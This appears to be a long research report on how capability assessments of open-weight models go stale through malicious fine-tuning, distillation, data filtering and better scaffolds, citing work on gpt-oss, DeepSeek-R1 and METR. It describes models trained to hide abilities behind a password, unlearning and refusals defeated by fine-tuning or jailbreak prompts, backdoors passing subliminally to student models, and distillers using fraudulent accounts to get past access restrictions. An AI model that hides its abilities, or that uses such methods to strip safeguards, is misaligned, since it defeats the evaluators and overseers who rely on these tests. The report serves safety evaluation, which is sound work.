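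In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training on security puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and elicitation, but none raised the score by more than four percentage points.

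### How the test informed the release

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High capability, and whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what people could do in biology with open models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after training with OpenAI's best methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues write that these results, along with threat models and available safeguards, contributed to the decision to release the model.

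Before publication, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to critique the work. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the data and methods, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it added a new test of laboratory procedures and tried stronger scaffolds.

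SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. On four automated biology tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included agent tasks and manual red-teaming, the model was less reliable than o3 and its work had less depth.

DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available when SecureBio began work. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. This reduced the estimated effect of releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

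This comparison was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss further training and a browser but gave the three rivals neither. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the rivals, so the comparison probably overstates any lead gpt-oss had over them. The error is on the cautious side for judging whether the release added risk.

Comparing a model with its rivals can't establish that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, and they recommend judging absolute risk as well.

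### How far the result extends

OpenAI's study is the strongest published evidence that the gains are modest, because OpenAI made a serious effort to find large ones. A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work, or an attacker with a small budget, would have far fewer resources than OpenAI did. In this case, the results directly support OpenAI's default of adding no safety measures for models derived from one below High.

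The gains were probably modest because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues expected more of it to bring targeted improvements, but no dramatic shift in general ability. The result may therefore not apply to a base model, or to one released with only light post-training. The same training could improve such a model much more, even if the final model were no better than gpt-oss.

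OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release. The outside reviewers reduced this conflict of interest but did not repeat the training independently. The training data also covered an incomplete set of skills, and the scaffolds were fairly simple. OpenAI describes its cyber results as likely lower bounds.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Several tests have margins of error of a few percentage points, so a score 3 points below o3's is not good evidence that the fine-tuned model was weaker at hacking. In biology, o3 itself may not have been far below the High threshold, as OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The safest reading is that further training brought gpt-oss roughly to the level of a leading closed model of its time.

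That level is now out of date. Amazon (2026) published benchmark scores in December with its open-weight model, Ergo. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Ergo scored 46.2% and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3%, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation. The benchmark does not test dangerous capability, but poor general skill as an agent held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, and the best open models have since become much better agents. Training on security tasks might therefore add more to a 2026 model than it did to gpt-oss, or the model might already have the ability without that training.

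### Recovering abilities that a model does not show

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has by hiding one themselves and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. They mainly used models with about 7 billion weights and tested them on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

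On tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. An evaluator may therefore be able to reveal a hidden ability in a hazardous subject by training the model on examples from a harmless one, though this worked less well when the lock had never applied to the harmless subject.

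The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Tests of successive versions can have the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which could have lowered the newer model's score.

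Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a correct answer, rather than examples, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked models' weak attempts were sometimes right, but did worse in mathematics, where the attempts were so poor that there was little success to reinforce. The same problem could arise in a dangerous-capability test where a model always scores zero, as gpt-oss did on the simulated networks. Further training might then fail either because the model lacks the ability or because it never produces a first success to reinforce.

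Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that an ability a model hides for a reason other than a password might be harder to find. A password is a simple switch, and their models had recently practised the skills behind it. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, instead of afterwards, recovery still succeeded but took two to four times as much data.

Later research found similar weaknesses in unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods, so the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. Casper and colleagues also cite 2025 studies by Hofstätter and colleagues and by Che and colleagues as evidence that modifying a model can bring out harmful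 abilities even when the released version seems relatively safe.

Failing a test after careful fine-tuning is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than failing it with prompts alone. This strengthens OpenAI's cyber result for gpt-oss, because training on hundreds of security challenges would probably have revealed at least some of any large hidden hacking ability.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the base model

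If later training mostly recovers what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep it from ever learning the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on the same collection after removing documents that appeared to concern hazardous biology, about 8% of the total in the main training phase. The models were otherwise identical and were trained on the same amount of text, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between different companies' products.

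The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the hazardous topics and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about those topics. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model takes in or produces). Safeguards added after the main training run have typically failed within a few hundred steps.

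O'Brien and colleagues tried no more than those 300 million tokens, so it is unknown how much training would restore the filtered knowledge. The original training used 550 billion tokens, so this was about 0.06% as much. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At €2 per GPU-hour, the price EngGPT2's developers assumed, this would cost about €70, whereas OpenAI imagined an attacker with millions of dollars. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can stop cheap attempts to restore knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a well-funded team could succeed.

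The effect of filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not increase. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous material. A low score on hazardous knowledge is therefore more likely to remain valid after a customer fine-tunes the model if the developer achieved that score by filtering.

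To measure knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues started from a public set of biology questions that Dombrowski and colleagues also used to estimate the safety gap. A model could score 46% on the original set just by choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a version of the test that did not list the choices.

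When O'Brien and colleagues supplied passages containing the answers, filtering alone did not stop the models from using them. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers note that a model that relies on a supplied passage may add little if the user could have found the same passage with a search engine. This is more reassuring for simple facts than for tasks that require combining and applying many sources.

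#### Later tests of filtering

OpenAI's filtering had much less effect. The company removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well in biology.

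These results don't necessarily conflict. Training data with half as many biology papers may still include every important fact several times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the hazardous topics altogether. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how developers do it. They add that it is hard to compare results precisely because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

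Filtering may also work less well in models that learn from biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which harmful knowledge could persist in such models and be recovered with common techniques, including fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless. A developer therefore needs to try to restore the missing ability, because a list of the removed data doesn't show whether the ability can be recovered.

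### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

It is unclear whether any developer has published a comparable test of an open-weight model released in 2026. According to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, capability scores for new models appear on public leaderboards within hours, but developers measure safety privately and by their own standards.

The clearest call for such tests comes from a framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Z.ai, a model developer, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also reject the idea that earlier test results automatically carry over to a changed model, and recommend that developers retest whatever a material change affects. Material changes include changes in post-training methods,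 in an agent's abilities or in how the company releases the model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first examined it in controlled settings, then other users got access through the company's servers, and finally Z.ai released the weights. This order gives a developer time to discover a problem while it can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai completed "safety evaluations" before releasing the weights, but they do not say in that account whether these included training the model to be more dangerous.

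In October 2026, Meta released a still larger open model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta had earlier tested Muse Spark Contemplating without safeguards, but that is a different version, so the test does not settle the risk from Muse Spark Open. Testing without safeguards is also less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because it measures only the ability a model already has, not what an attacker could add.

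## Distillation from stronger models into smaller ones

OpenAI used its own tasks and rewards when it tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous. A developer can also improve a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. Test results for a small model can therefore go out of date when another company releases a better model to train it on.

Distillation has produced very large gains in mathematics. Distilled models with 32 billion parameters have solved nearly three-quarters of the problems in a hard competition, while an ordinary model of the same size solved about a quarter. Gains in other subjects are less even, and there is little public evidence about dangerous fields.

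### How a teacher's reasoning becomes training text

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes out its reasoning for each of a set of problems, including false starts and checks, and then gives an answer. The student trains on the reasoning as well as the answer, because an answer such as "204" doesn't show how to reach it. The student predicts each token of the text in turn, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more likely. After enough examples, the student writes similar reasoning for new problems.

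This method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can send the teacher requests and see its reasoning can use it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, which gives the student detailed feedback on its own attempts. Few companies offer outsiders those probabilities in full, so on-policy distillation mostly suits developers who have the teacher's weights.

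### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Distillation of reasoning became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company also used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them. These models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning, though it expected that doing so would have improved them further.

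DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores from before the training. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen, the nearest substitutes are the scores of its ordinary chat version, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *s1*. The table includes AIME 2024, 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond | Source |
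|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen 7 billion, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Llama 8 billion, distilled | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen 14 billion, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen 32 billion, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Llama 70 billion, distilled | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
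| Qwen 32 billion, ordinary chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Qwen 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1, the teacher (671 billion) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* |

On AIME, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen solved 8 of the 30 problems. The distilled version solved about 22 on average, and R1, which is about 21 times larger, solved about 24. The smallest distilled model solved three times as many as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on the science questions. Distillation evidently taught it to work through mathematics problems without giving it a large model's knowledge.

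DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The resulting model scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled version, and lower on every other test in the comparison. In earlier trials, reinforcement learning had not meaningfully improved the AIME scores of either a 7-billion-weight or a 16-billion-weight model. It did help a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version.

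DeepSeek concluded that distillation improves a small model more than reinforcement learning does and takes less compute, but that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. An evaluator who estimated a small model's potential from the compute its owner had for reinforcement learning would have missed most of the gain from distillation, because DeepSeek had already used the necessary compute to train the teacher.

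### A thousand examples

Within weeks, two groups found that much of the improvement required far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The number of AIME problems Qwen solved rose from 8 to 15 (26.7% to 50.0%). Making the model think longer added two more.

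The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At €2 per GPU-hour, that would cost €14. Training the base model of Olmo 3, which has about the same number of weights, took 1.12 million GPU-hours, so this fine-tuning used roughly 0.0006% as much. The 7 GPU-hours don't include the work of finding the right examples. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,000 questions with reasoning, and training on a random 1,000 of these raised the score only to 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, which is one more problem solved than with the 1,000 selected examples.

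In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples and raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. People wrote some of the solutions, and models, including R1, wrote others, so this was only partly distillation. They do not report a training cost, but it was probably also small, given the similar number of examples. Training instead on 100,000 examples from a popular collection with less careful reasoning lowered the score to 6.5%.

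The two groups started from the same weights but reported different scores for them. Muennighoff and colleagues got 26.7% from a single attempt at each problem with the randomness turned off, while Ye and colleagues got 16.5% by averaging 16 attempts. With only 30 problems, this difference in method was enough to produce a 10-point gap. A company that compared one group's score for one version with the other group's score for the next could see an improvement where there was none.

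### Gains outside mathematics and code

Scientific reasoning often improves along with mathematics. LIMO's examples were all mathematical, yet its GPQA score rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. Several studies from 2026 found the same pattern with on-policy distillation. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, a student trained only on mathematics went from 38.9% to 54.4% on GPQA with the standard method. *SimpleOPD* reports a rise from 1.7 to 5.0 on a test of scientific research problems, which is still a very low score. In *SimOPD*, every distillation method tested improved a small student's scores on two science tests and one test of broad knowledge after training on mathematics alone.

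Other abilities changed little. The student that gained 15.5 points on GPQA fell from 26.3% to 25.9% on a test of following instructions. *PADD* (2026) measured general knowledge and coding after training on mathematics, and its best method averaged 52.0%, compared with 52.2% for the model without that training. The gains therefore seem largest on tasks that benefit from long reasoning about facts the student already has. If so, distillation in mathematics would improve performance more on dangerous tasks that require planning and calculation than on those that depend on obscure facts, but these studies did not test dangerous tasks.

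The subject of the training questions is a poor predictor of what a student model will learn. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used a teacher that was good at mathematics but gave the students only questions about code or science. The students generally improved at mathematics anyway, and even questions about following instructions transferred some mathematical ability. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. A developer who distils a model to improve its coding therefore can't assume that its other abilities have stayed the same.

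Students can also pick up a teacher's weaknesses. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a teacher that was too narrowly specialised produced a student with the highest score on the target task and much lower scores on others. A teacher with more balanced training produced a more balanced student. This happened even though teacher and student belonged to different model families. In another comparison, a specialist with 8 billion weights was a better teacher than a general model with 14 billion, so a teacher's size does not by itself determine how much a student will gain.

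### New ability or hidden ability?

Researchers disagree about whether distillation teaches a student something new or brings out what its base model could already do. Muennighoff and colleagues take the second view, suggesting that the model had seen so much reasoning during pre-training that 1,000 examples were enough to activate the ability. Ye and colleagues make the same argument, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates it, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights".

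In the s1 experiment, the student improved greatly even though an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked answers it was trained on to be correct. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from solutions that were wrong almost half the time, so it more likely learned to work at length and check itself. R1's history also fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of an early version from 15.6% to 77.9% without a teacher, by rewarding right answers in the right format.

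Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older Qwen model on their 817 examples. This model had the same design and size as the newer one but weaker pre-training in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The examples could not make up for its weaker pre-training.

The gains from larger datasets are harder to explain this way. The Qwen model distilled on 800,000 examples beat the two small-data models by 15 to 23 points, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. The teacher's quality matters too. They list two other 32-billion-weight students, each trained on 17,000 examples. The one taught by QwQ-32B-Preview scored 43.3% on AIME, and the one taught by the stronger R1 scored 63.3%. A better teacher might add more ability, or it might only bring out more of what the student already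 had. The second explanation remains possible because Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor examples left much of a password-locked model's hidden skill unrecovered.

How much a small set of examples can teach probably differs between skills. A student model can learn habits, such as checking an answer, from few examples. Facts missing from its weights have to come from the training text or from outside sources, and a thousand examples can contain only a limited number of facts.

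The two views imply different errors in carrying a test result over from the original model to a distilled one. If distillation brings out hidden ability, the original model's low score was already misleading, since anyone with a good teacher model and a few GPU-hours could have raised it. Evaluators can address this by fine-tuning the original on strong examples before testing it. The result would then apply to many later students of the same base model, at least until better teachers appeared.

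If distillation adds ability, the original model's score may have been accurate, but it applies only to that model. Each student then needs its own test, and the best a student could do depends on which teachers exist. What someone could cheaply make from the Qwen model changed between 2024 and January 2025, even though its weights stayed the same.

Neither view supports giving a distilled model its base model's prompt-only score. OpenAI's default for derived models relies on the teacher's score, which is safer, but a student can outperform its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, the student scored 54.4% on GPQA after training, compared with 51.8% for the smaller specialist that taught it.

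### Measuring transfer in dangerous fields

To compare distillation across subjects, researchers use a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

Suppose a small model solves 30% of a set of crossword clues and a large one solves 80%. After training on the large model's solutions, the small model solves 50%. It has recovered 40% of the gap between the two models, since (50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.4.

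By this measure, the s1 student recovered 70% of the AIME gap with its Gemini teacher, which scored 60.0%. R1's 32-billion-weight student recovered about 86%, if the chat version's 26.7% is used in place of the student's missing score from before distillation. The student that outscored its teacher on GPQA recovered 120%.

The recovered share depends on the teacher's score as well as the student's. If the crossword teacher had scored 90% and the student had still reached 50%, the share would have been 33%, although the student was just as capable. A falling share may therefore mean only that teachers have improved. To judge danger, evaluators also need the student's final score and some idea of what score would be dangerous.

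In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs and recovered about 40% of such a gap in a dangerous field. That is well below the shares in mathematics, but still too large a change to reasonably leave out of a carry-over rule. Further training added little to gpt-oss, but OpenAI had already trained that model extensively with reinforcement learning.

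The result also complicates the argument that safeguards make a strong model safe enough to release. A company usually asks what its own users could do with the model. If outputs that pass the safeguards can improve someone else's model, the release also affects the risk from models that the company does not control and has never tested.

### Whether refusals survive

Direct measurements of student models' refusals before and after distillation are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit distillation copies capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying, but there are good reasons to think the warning is right.

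A student model learns from the text it is trained on, so if that text consists of solved mathematics problems, the student has no refusals to imitate. The teacher's filters do not transfer to the student, whatever the text contains. Distillation may also weaken any refusals the student already had, as other fine-tuning does. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, training a model on new content weakened its refusals far more than training it on its own answers did, and the teacher's answers are new content to the student.

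The teacher may also have weak refusals. DeepSeek tested R1 and V3, an earlier model built on the same base, with 1,120 questions about unsafe subjects. Without the company's external filters, V3 gave unsafe answers 17.6% of the time and R1 25.2%. When DeepSeek added prompts designed to defeat safeguards, V3's rate rose to 36.4% and R1's to 85.9%. With the filters on, R1's rate under the same attack was 4.3%. Most of R1's protection therefore came from the filters, which neither a downloaded copy nor a student model would have.

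A developer could include refusals in the distillation data or restore them with later training. Either way, testing the teacher's refusals would not show whether this had worked on the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can acquire some of its teacher's tendencies from text that has no visible connection with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

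Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, when teacher and student shared a base model. It did not appear between models that had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when two networks begin from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it toward the other, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that teacher and student must share the internal structures that connect a preference with slight changes in the choice of numbers. Without them, the student cannot recover the preference from the numbers.

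Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists and varied what the students had in common with their teachers. They then counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

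| What teacher and student shared | Runs that exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover models with only 160 million weights, and the last row pairs such models with larger ones of a different design. One student's preference rose by 61 points even with different starting weights and data order, so a low median does not rule out a large effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects.

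Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that whether the trait appeared could depend on the wording around a question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test left them out. An evaluator who used different instructions could easily have missed the trait.

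*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other studies have passed on backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) and a simple capability in the same way as the harmless fondness for wolves. The risk is greatest when a company distils one of its own models into another with the same base. Removing suspicious text from the training data would not reliably stop the transfer, and developers could not fully predict it by testing the teacher. Tang and colleagues made pairs of teachers with about equally strong preferences, learned from differently arranged documents, and one passed on much less than the other. They also got more consistent transfer, with less training, from on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training.

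When one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, the two usually have different base models, so subliminal transfer is likely to be weaker. The student can still learn whatever the outputs explicitly contain.

### What laboratories say about unauthorised distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic made a similar accusation, involving 28 million responses, against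 operators with links to Alibaba.

By September, the dispute had become diplomatic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale adds that distillation is harder to block when a developer buys other people's conversations with a model.

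In October, Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested its new defences had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce the 16 million exchanges it reported in February to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its six student models, and s1 used only 1,000, so the percentage of data blocked is not a direct measure of how much capability is protected. The defences may still be effective, since matching a leading model in many fields takes far more data than improving at competition mathematics, and they may also make the remaining data less useful.

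These statements concern how much text the accused companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Measuring that improvement would require knowing what each company did with the text and how its models would have performed without it.

Developers can also distil a model without meaning to. DeepSeek used only ordinary web pages and e-books to pre-train the base model behind R1, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

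### The lag of open-weight models

If distillation spreads capabilities quickly, open-weight models should lag only a little behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured this lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones and counted the months between the releases of models with similar scores.

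AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of a weaker Claude model released seven months before it.

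AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It had earlier used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months. The cyber estimate may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance. However, it rests on only two models, and AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found in July 2026 that a newer open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models in cybersecurity.

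The lag between closed and open models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can contain a capability. V4-Pro refused some of the tasks, but refusals barely hindered the tests. The open models were also cheaper to run. One full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that it may differ for the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

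Distillation from closed models would explain a short lag, but so would other causes. Open developers read the same research, buy more computing power and can run their own reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Knowing that a result is possible also helps them decide what to try. The lag also depends on when closed companies release their models. If they held a finished model back for longer, the lag would shrink even if open developers worked no faster.

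Separating these causes would require training two copies of the same base model, one with a closed model's outputs and one without, and running the same cyber tests on both. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models came close to this comparison for mathematics. AISI compared finished products whose training data it did not control, so its figures show how quickly open models caught up, but not how.

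## Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Fine-tuning and distillation change a model's weights. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds can change what a model achieves without changing its weights, so a capability result can go out of date even when the developer has released nothing new.

The size of the change varies widely. It tends to be large when nobody has trained the model to act as an agent or when the original testers used poor tools, and smaller when the developer has already trained the model well for agent work. METR observed both in a 2024 experiment that is still the cleanest public comparison of versions built on one base model.

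### How a scaffold turns a text model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't run a program or open a web page. A scaffold adds these abilities by running the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and instructions for requesting them. The model replies with a request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model, which chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

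Suppose a model has to repair a website that has stopped working. It can only list likely causes in a single reply, but in a loop it can read the error log, find that the disk is full, delete some temporary files and check that the site loads.

This simple loop is known as ReAct. Other scaffolds do more between steps. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

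The same weights can score differently under two scaffolds because many failures have little to do with the model's ability. In its elicitation guidelines, METR calls a failure "spurious" if evaluators could easily fix it and the fix would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might wait for approval from a person who isn't there. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also describes trade-offs, where a change helps with one task but hurts another. For instance, careful checking prevents mistakes but can use up the model's allowance for the task before it finishes.

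METR recommends fixing every spurious failure or counting the attempt as a success. It recommends that evaluators try to fix real failures on practice tasks, then accept any that remain in the actual test. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and how much METR's own scaffolds could add. It tested three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the version OpenAI first released, and an update from June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, so that a difference in scores could not come from a new pre-training run.

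The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, some written by METR and others taken from public benchmarks. The agents had to fix faults on servers, build simple web services, answer hard science questions with the help of a browser, and estimate unfamiliar quantities. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight, coding and computer systems 36%, cybersecurity 2% and AI research 1%. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. It also gave each attempt enough tokens that scores had stopped rising by the time agents reached the limit.

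METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

- **Basic:** a short prompt and two tools, which ran commands and Python programs.
- **Chat:** the same idea, but using OpenAI's own formats for messages and tool requests.
- **All tools:** additional tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, as well as better prompts and fewer crashes.
- **All tools with a reward model:** eight proposed actions at every step, from which a second model chose the best. METR had fine-tuned this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

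With the basic scaffold, the base model completed 5% of the tasks, even though METR had added an example of good agent behaviour to its prompt. The June 2023 version completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR gives the gain from OpenAI's post-training as 26 percentage points, which differs slightly from the gap between these scores because they are rounded. METR's best agent gained about as much from running on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

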